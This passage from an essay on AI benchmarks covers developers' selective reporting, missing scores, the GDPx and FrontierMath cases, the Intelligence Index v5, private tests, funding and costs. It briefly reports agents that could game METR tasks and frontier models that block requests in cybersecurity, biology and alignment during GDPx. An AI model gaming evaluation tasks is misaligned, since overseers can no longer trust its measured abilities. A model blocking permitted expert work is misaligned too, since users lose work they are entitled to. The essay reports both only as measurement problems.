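This advice comes mainly from looking at famous benchmarks. Wei, Hendrycks, Woodside and Chen do not compare the successes with a full set of failures, so they can't tell which features made benchmarks succeed. Suppose, for example, that 20 famous benchmarks all have a single-number score. If 95% of forgotten benchmarks had one too, the single number would explain almost none of the difference in success.

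Wei's later record seems to support the advice. Wei was the first author of both SimpleQA and BrowseComp. Of the 117 models in Zhu's sample, developers reported SimpleQA results for 27 and BrowseComp results for 36. But OpenAI published both benchmarks, and a benchmark from a leading developer gets attention whatever its design. Wei also defines success by use and trust rather than accuracy, so a popular benchmark that ranked models in the wrong order would count as a success until people noticed.

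In the talk, Chen illustrates the advice with well-known successes such as GPQA and MMLU. The funding applications Snorkel receives could provide better evidence, because they presumably include many benchmarks that will fail. Snorkel could record the features of every proposal now and count how many developers report results on each benchmark two years later. Its funding decisions would complicate the comparison, since money also helps a benchmark succeed.

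### Counts of benchmarks in developers' reports

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developers' reports from 2022 to 2025 and kept those that appeared in at least five reports. They do not state how many met this threshold, and their final sample of 60 doesn't show the number, because they also removed and added benchmarks for other reasons.

Zhu and colleagues found even more variety in a shorter period. The reports on the 117 models they studied, released between 2025 and April 2026, mention 416 benchmarks. Only 158 were left after they removed those with scores for fewer than three models and made other checks, so most of the 416 probably appeared in the reports of only one or two models.

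The table shows how many models had a reported score on some of the better-known benchmarks. The last column weights each model by its estimated capability, using the "impact" scores that Zhu and colleagues publish.

| Benchmark | Models with a reported score | Share of the 117 models | Share weighted by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 52% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 48% | 59% |
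| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 40% | 33% |
| BrowseComp | 36 | 31% | 42% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 9% | 4% |
| GDPval-AA | 9 | 8% | 12% |
| HumanEval | 4 | 3% | 2% |

Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp are more common in reports on strong models, while GSM8K and HumanEval now appear mainly in reports on weaker ones. The weights make this pattern look slightly stronger than it is, because they are also higher for models with scores on many benchmarks.

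Only a small share of model pairs can be compared directly, even on popular benchmarks. If a share *q* of models has a score on a benchmark, about *q*² of pairs can be compared on it. With developers' own scores, that is about 27% of pairs on AIME 2025, 16% on MMLU-Pro, and less than 1% on GDPval-AA. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* also found limited overlap among the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported by August 2025.

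The fact that leading developers report a benchmark is little evidence that it can rank their models. In Zhu's data, a benchmark's use in testing capable models was only weakly related to how well it separated models or how much headroom it had left.

Developers can adopt new benchmarks quickly. At least 15 of the 52 benchmarks in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* first appeared in 2025, so they were less than eight months old when a developer reported them. The study also found that developers tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models score highly on it. Sometimes they move to a smaller or harder version, as with MATH and MATH-500.

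MMLU disappeared more slowly. It was still a common choice when *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) reviewed the documentation of five large developers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists it for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, though the entry might refer to the translated version of the exam. By August, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. MMLU may have stayed in frontier reports for more than two years after Google reported a 90.0% score for Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

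### Why a score may be missing

A developer may not report a benchmark score because the benchmark has saturated, running it costs too much, the result was unflattering, or the developer never considered running it. The study of Indian models treats all these cases as "not reported" because the public record rarely shows the reason.

The same study gives an example from coding. Claude Opus 5 had the best published score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%, compared with 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol led on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench, but Anthropic had not published scores for Opus 5 on any of those. Counting first places would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by three to one, although the two models could be compared on only one of the four benchmarks.

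Cost may help explain gaps on agent benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. Smaller developers may not be able to afford that.

The pattern of missing scores offers some clues about why developers leave out a benchmark. If all the leading developers drop it soon after scores pass 90%, saturation is the likely reason. If mostly small developers omit an expensive benchmark, cost is more likely. If a developer reported the benchmark for its previous model and competitors still report it, an unflattering result becomes more plausible. Only an independent run can show how the model would have scored.

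Selective reporting can make equal models look different. Suppose two equally capable models take 20 benchmarks, and the gaps between their scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each developer publishes only the benchmarks its own model wins, the two reports will have no benchmark in common, and each can show an average lead of about 4 points even though every published score is genuine.

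Developers can also select among versions of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table made this way can show a set of scores that no single model achieved.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that such practices were widespread. They estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that at least one frontier developer had reported and from ten that none had. If developers were tuning their models to the reported benchmarks or choosing results strategically, their models should look stronger on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect. It also couldn't detect an advantage that all developers shared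 equally, because the reported benchmarks would then look easier.

### Where ease of use conflicts with good measurement

Wei, Hendrycks and Woodside all want a single headline number, because busy researchers won't report eight separate scores. A single number can combine several requirements. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that books the right flight but breaks the airline's fare rules fails the task. But the overall score doesn't show whether a weak agent books the wrong flights or ignores the rules. Benchmark builders can largely avoid this problem by promoting one number and publishing the results for each item alongside it.

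Researchers also disagree about how often to update a benchmark. Hendrycks and Woodside advise against frequent changes, which make scores hard to compare over time, while Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes to limit tuning to the test. A builder can refresh the test and keep scores comparable by numbering the versions and rerunning older models on each new one, if there is money for the extra runs.

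Secrecy is harder to combine with wide use. Wei warns that a hidden test set adds a lot of friction. Researchers like to test a model repeatedly during training, which is impractical if the benchmark's owner has to do every run. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar's sample were private, which fits this explanation. Wei passes on Stanford researcher Christopher Manning's suggestion to pair a public set with a private one, like GSM8K and GSM1k, so researchers can still use the public set for daily work.

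Openness also helps outsiders find faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed repairs for what Wang and colleagues counted as 21 separate faults. Wang and colleagues' auditing agent found 14 of these independently by reading the tasks and the records of earlier runs. Nobody outside the owner's team could have done this with a secret benchmark.

Low scores at launch attract developers, but selecting tasks to produce them can be unfair. Hendrycks and Woodside advise benchmark builders to make performance look low by removing the parts that current systems have solved, since researchers who see a score of 90% will assume there is little left to do. Removing those parts is a form of model-based filtering, so it can put the models used as filters at a disadvantage.

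### GDPx

GDPx shows how attractive low scores are. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it with 14 specialised data companies and released it on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues call it "a true frontier-level benchmark" because the best model scores just 12%.

They discuss designing tasks that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time, and say that making these tasks hard for the right reasons takes real expertise. Choosing tasks only by expert judgment of difficulty would not disadvantage any particular model. But if builders run those two models, keep the tasks they fail and then rank them on the same tasks, both are at a disadvantage. For example, a task that a model solves 30% of the time has a 53% chance of being kept under a rule that allows at most one success in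 five attempts. Running the models again would remove only part of this disadvantage, and the rest could make a newcomer such as Gemini 4 Carbon look better than it is by comparison.

In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly 0, so those two fields can't yet tell models apart. If all eleven fields count equally, an overall score of 12% means an average of about 15% on the other nine.

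GDPx seems to separate tiers of models. Kan and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models dominate the top of the ranking, with Gemini 4 Carbon close to them and open-weight models well behind. They were pleased that the ranking matched their own impressions of the models. This match is a useful but weak first check, because they held those impressions before they saw the scores.

Safety filters complicate the ranking further. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers their overall scores, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those fields. A blocked request is a failure for a company choosing a cybersecurity model, and a model called Muse Wonder Full came out clearly ahead in that field. But someone comparing abilities learns little from a blocked request about what the model could have done. A developer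 whose filters lower its score also has a reason to leave GDPx out of its model reports, and readers could not easily tell whether it did so for that reason or because the model performed poorly.

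## How evaluation organisations choose, run and pay for benchmarks

Developers choose which scores to publish, so two models often have no reported benchmark in common. Independent evaluators fill some of these gaps by running the same tests on many developers' models. They can also bring a new benchmark into wide use quickly, because a single evaluator can test dozens of models on it.

### How new tests get in

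Artificial Analysis mostly runs benchmarks built by others. In its announcements, it gives a reason for each change, for instance that models have saturated a test, but no numerical threshold that a new benchmark must pass. Benchmark builders are often partners. The software company Zapier, for example, supplied a private set of 657 business workflows. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate index for cyber defence, built from open benchmarks and ones that partners contributed. The launch partners include IBM and NVIDIA, which also develop models, so a company could help write a test used to evaluate its own model.

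Epoch AI runs existing benchmarks and commissions new ones. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, mathematicians propose unsolved problems and write programs that can check a solution, and Greg Burnham reviews every proposal. For the benchmarks it administers, Epoch AI reports scores only for models it can run itself.

METR writes most of its own tasks, but it has also offered bounties for tasks from outsiders and published a list of what it looks for in them. The 73 tasks it added in January 2026 had not made it into the original suite but later passed its quality checks. METR also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily game the task. It had no rigid selection rule, and thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones as a result. A builder who expects to update a benchmark can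 reduce this problem by writing down the selection rule first.

The ARC Prize Foundation's own studio makes the games for ARC-AGI-3, so outsiders contribute harnesses rather than games. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, influences benchmark adoption mainly through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. METR moved to Inspect from its own system in January. Epoch AI also uses Inspect, and adapted its versions of GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test from Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made evaluations. A builder who contributes a working Inspect version saves several evaluators the programming work. Results can still differ, though. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in Inspect and its old system, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old one.

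Grants such as Snorkel AI's help people build benchmarks, but they don't commit any evaluator to running the result.

### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score, and its changes during 2026 show how much the choice of tests matters. Version 5, released on 27 October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and Artificial Analysis lists nine tests for it.

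| Test | Content | Weight | Tasks | Private | Change in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 91 | Yes | Kept |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5% | 657 | Yes | Kept |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 100 | No | Kept |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | 132 | Yes | Added |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | 66 | No | Kept |
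| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | 70 | No | Added |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | Yes | Revised |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall without guessing | 15% | 3,000 | Yes | Revised |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | 1,000 | No | Revised |

Three tests were removed from the index: GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts). GPQA Diamond had already been removed in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) called it saturated.

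Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its index from 20% in June to 40% in September, then to 45% and later 60%. It says it wants to make the index harder for developers to game. It counts a test as private if either the tasks or the answers are hidden. In September, for instance, CritPt counted because its solutions were secret.

The revision of CritPt used a mild form of model-based filtering. It removed the 30 questions, out of 70, that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. This loses little information but widens the gaps between models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 16 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the remaining 40 questions. If both models solved all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full set would be only 9 points.

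AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science carry 45% of the index's weight but have only 293 tasks between them. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between two models' index scores, before counting any error from AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings rather than percentages. Repeating runs and comparing models item by item would reduce this error somewhat. The top three models scored 58, 57 and 55, so their order is uncertain, but a gap of 12 points is far larger than chance would produce.

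### Why the open-weight gap went from 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis announced that open-weight models trailed the leader by 12 points in v5, up from 3. Scores from different versions are not comparable, but the gap within each version gives some context.

| Version | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0, January | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| v4.1, June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
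| v4.3, at launch | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| v4.3, late October | About 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| v5, 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

The January scores come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the June scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the v4.3 launch scores from a post by Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable in June, and the best available model was 12 points ahead.

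The 3-point gap seems to have lasted only a few days. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 on the old index. Four days later it scored 46 on the new index. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so calling it an open-weight model was slightly premature. The best models with published weights scored 32 on v5, 26 points behind the leader.

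Since Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't change, the wider gap must come from the tests. Perhaps its developer had tuned it to public tests, and the private ones revealed this. The new tests may instead be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. They may also cover different skills, some of which Kimi lacks.

The scores on individual tests are hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Each test's contribution to the 12 points is the gap on that test multiplied by its weight, and four tests account for nearly all of the total. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

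| Test | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests contribute about 7 points and the two private ones about 5, although each pair has a quarter of the weight. The other five tests make up half the index, and their contributions almost cancel out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on one of them, the public Terminal-Bench 4.0. An earlier result is also evidence against privacy being the main cause. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot's previous model came second on the fully private AA-Briefcase, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

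Tuning to public tests could still explain part of these gaps. Developers have had little time to train for Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public but new. They have had longer to train for Humanity's Last Exam, the public test on which HLE-Diamond is based, and HLE-Diamond has the widest gap of the four.

Comparing one model at different effort settings avoids differences in training data, and it gives better evidence that v5 spreads models out more. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest settings are 20 points apart in v4.3 and 29 in v5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's are 10 points apart in v4.3 and 20 in v5. If the whole scale had stretched by the same factor of 1.5 to 2, a 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points, and the rest of the 12-point gap would come from the choice of tasks. This is a rough estimate, since effort may matter more on long agent tasks than other differences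 between models do. But it is consistent with the nearly 7 of the 12 points that come from FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which was in v4.3.

So v5 probably does separate models better, but most of the apparent sharp fall in open-weight models' scores comes from what it tests. This doesn't make the new gap wrong. A laboratory that wants an agent for scientific research should care that Kimi scored 34% on such tasks, while a company that needs command-line work done may care more that Kimi came first on that. The index's weights reflect a judgment about which work matters, and no statistical test can show that 15% is the right weight for scientific tasks in a terminal.

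The gap between models is steadier when measured in time. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside v5 to track models on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the index to count the days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first proprietary model to reach the same score.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
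|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier than its predecessor had been. Its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had appeared. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still puts it 11 to 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index, so a gap of that size can correspond to a lag of about three months. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January on its own index.

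Forecasts based on a single index are fragile. Doubleword's *Prediction* extended the trend in the Intelligence Index and found that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026. But it also found that the average lag across many separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for all historical models, because every benchmark is a product of its era.

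### What a private test needs

Proprietary models usually run on their developers' servers, so the company being tested receives every question in a "private" test, even though the public and rival developers can't see them. The evaluator has to trust that company not to save the questions or train on them. Keeping the answers hidden too gives some extra protection. For CritPt, an official server grades the models' responses, so developers never need to receive the answer key.

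A developer that recognises an evaluator's account could also give it a better model than ordinary customers get. The founders of Artificial Analysis describe a "mystery shopper" policy against this in an interview transcribed in StationLM's *Latent Space*. The company runs some checks through accounts that the developer can't identify as an evaluator's. These checks can reveal special treatment, but they can't stop a developer from keeping the questions.

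A secure enclave, a protected computing environment that limits what each side can see, could address both problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the use of one in an audit involving Google DeepMind and AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies. Evaluators may also learn company secrets, which they have to keep confidential. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that METR has published how it protects such information.

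The public also has to trust whoever owns a private test. Cognition, for example, sells a coding agent, and outsiders can't check whether its FrontierCode tasks favour some models. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this problem for AA-Omniscience by publishing a subset of the questions, chosen so that models score about the same on the public and private sets. Outsiders can then inspect some examples. Private tests can still saturate, so owners must keep paying for new questions that few people will ever see.

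### FrontierMath's funding and access

Funding from a developer can complicate a private test, as it did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but did not explain who owned the problems or who had seen the solutions.

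After *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and other critiques questioned Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI, Epoch described the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

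Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and said it got this only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to critics that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and also cited the holdout set as a safeguard. But bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the holdout set did not exist yet, so it could not have been used to check o3's announced score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before the o3 announcement.

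A developer that promises not to train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model, improve its harness or decide which kinds of mathematics to train the model on. Only one developer had access to the problems, so any benefit could have distorted the ranking.

The holdout set is only a weak safeguard. OpenAI would receive the 50 problem statements without the solutions, but a company with good mathematicians or models could work out some of the answers itself. The set is also small. For a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and 250 others has a standard error of 6.7 points. Access would have to raise the model's score on the 250 problems by about 19 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

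Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the problems before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Making these commitments earlier would have prevented most of the surprise. They did not change who owned the problems, and OpenAI had already commissioned another, harder set.

### Who pays the evaluators

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to businesses and runs private benchmarks for AI companies, according to Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*. Some of its customers may therefore have models in its rankings. Its founders say that nobody can pay for better results. Andrew Ng, whose criterion for a good evaluation was cited earlier, is an investor.

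AVERI has a stricter policy. Miles Brundage, who leads it, says it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab for running models. Credits are less open to abuse than cash because an evaluator can spend them only on computing. Still, an evaluator that depends on credits would find it harder to work if a developer withdrew them after a bad result.

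New benchmarks may not get even that support. Ofir Press, posting as ofirpress, notes that developers usually agree to give free credits only once a benchmark is quite popular. Builders must then find other money for the first runs, which could make the benchmark popular. Builders who ask for credits also let the developer know which account to watch.

Brundage suggests pooling money from the industry, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that third parties run all the benchmarks that developers report with a new model. It would also bar these organisations from depending on any single funder or giving AI companies seats on their boards. Pooling weakens the link between a developer's payment and its score. But pooling doesn't help if all the developers who pay would prefer an easier test, so the evaluator also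 needs control over which benchmarks it runs.

### What benchmarks cost

Firm figures for the cost of building a benchmark are rare. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval. MirrorCode had one main engineer, and Adamczewski thinks three would have made the work much faster. Adamczewski also guessed that AI tools doubled the speed of the work, but warned that people are bad at estimating this.

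Running costs are better documented. On v5 of the Intelligence Index, the average cost per task at the highest effort setting varied widely between leading models.

| Model | Cost per task | Cost of 4,400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $13.04 | $57,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.04 | $44,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6.24 | $27,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.27 | $5,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.96 | $4,200 |

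The last column shows what it would cost to run one model on the number of similar tasks that the unpaired formula requires to detect a 3-point gap. Comparing models item by item cuts this cost by more than half, but long agent tasks can cost much more than the average. Kimi K3, for example, took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase. These costs help explain why new agent benchmarks often have fewer than 150 tasks.

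Cost also affects how models rank. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, so it might come first under a fixed budget per task.

### Whether rising costs doom benchmarks

The pessimistic argument is that each new benchmark costs more and lasts for less time. A $2 million benchmark that separates frontier models for two years costs about $83,000 per month of use, but if it lasts only four months, it costs $500,000 per month. A team that needs six months to build a benchmark may also find that models have saturated it before release. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, adds that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

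On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski and Burnham accept that benchmark costs are rising but argue that the information is becoming more valuable too. As AI becomes more powerful, it matters more what it can do and which system is better. Adamczewski adds that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue rather than against what academics used to spend.

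They also think builders can work faster. Burnham recommends starting with a few tasks from the harder end of the planned range and abandoning the project if models solve them. Once the design is settled, several people can write tasks at once. AI can help with the programming, though Burnham has found it poor at proposing suitable open mathematics problems. For work that needs human judges, Burnham suggests using contests that already have them, as Google did when it submitted its model's solutions to the judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But such results arrive slowly, and an evaluator can't rerun the contest whenever a new model comes out.

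Burnham's strongest argument is that a benchmark is possible wherever people want AI to do a task and it still fails after half a day of attempts to make it succeed. This is a good reason to think that benchmark builders won't run out of material, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for their work. Many people benefit from a trustworthy ranking without paying for one, and the companies with the most money to spend on benchmarks make the models being tested. These companies can also build their own tests and keep the results private. As benchmarks become more valuable, AI companies could therefore build more and better ones internally while independent evaluators remain short of money.
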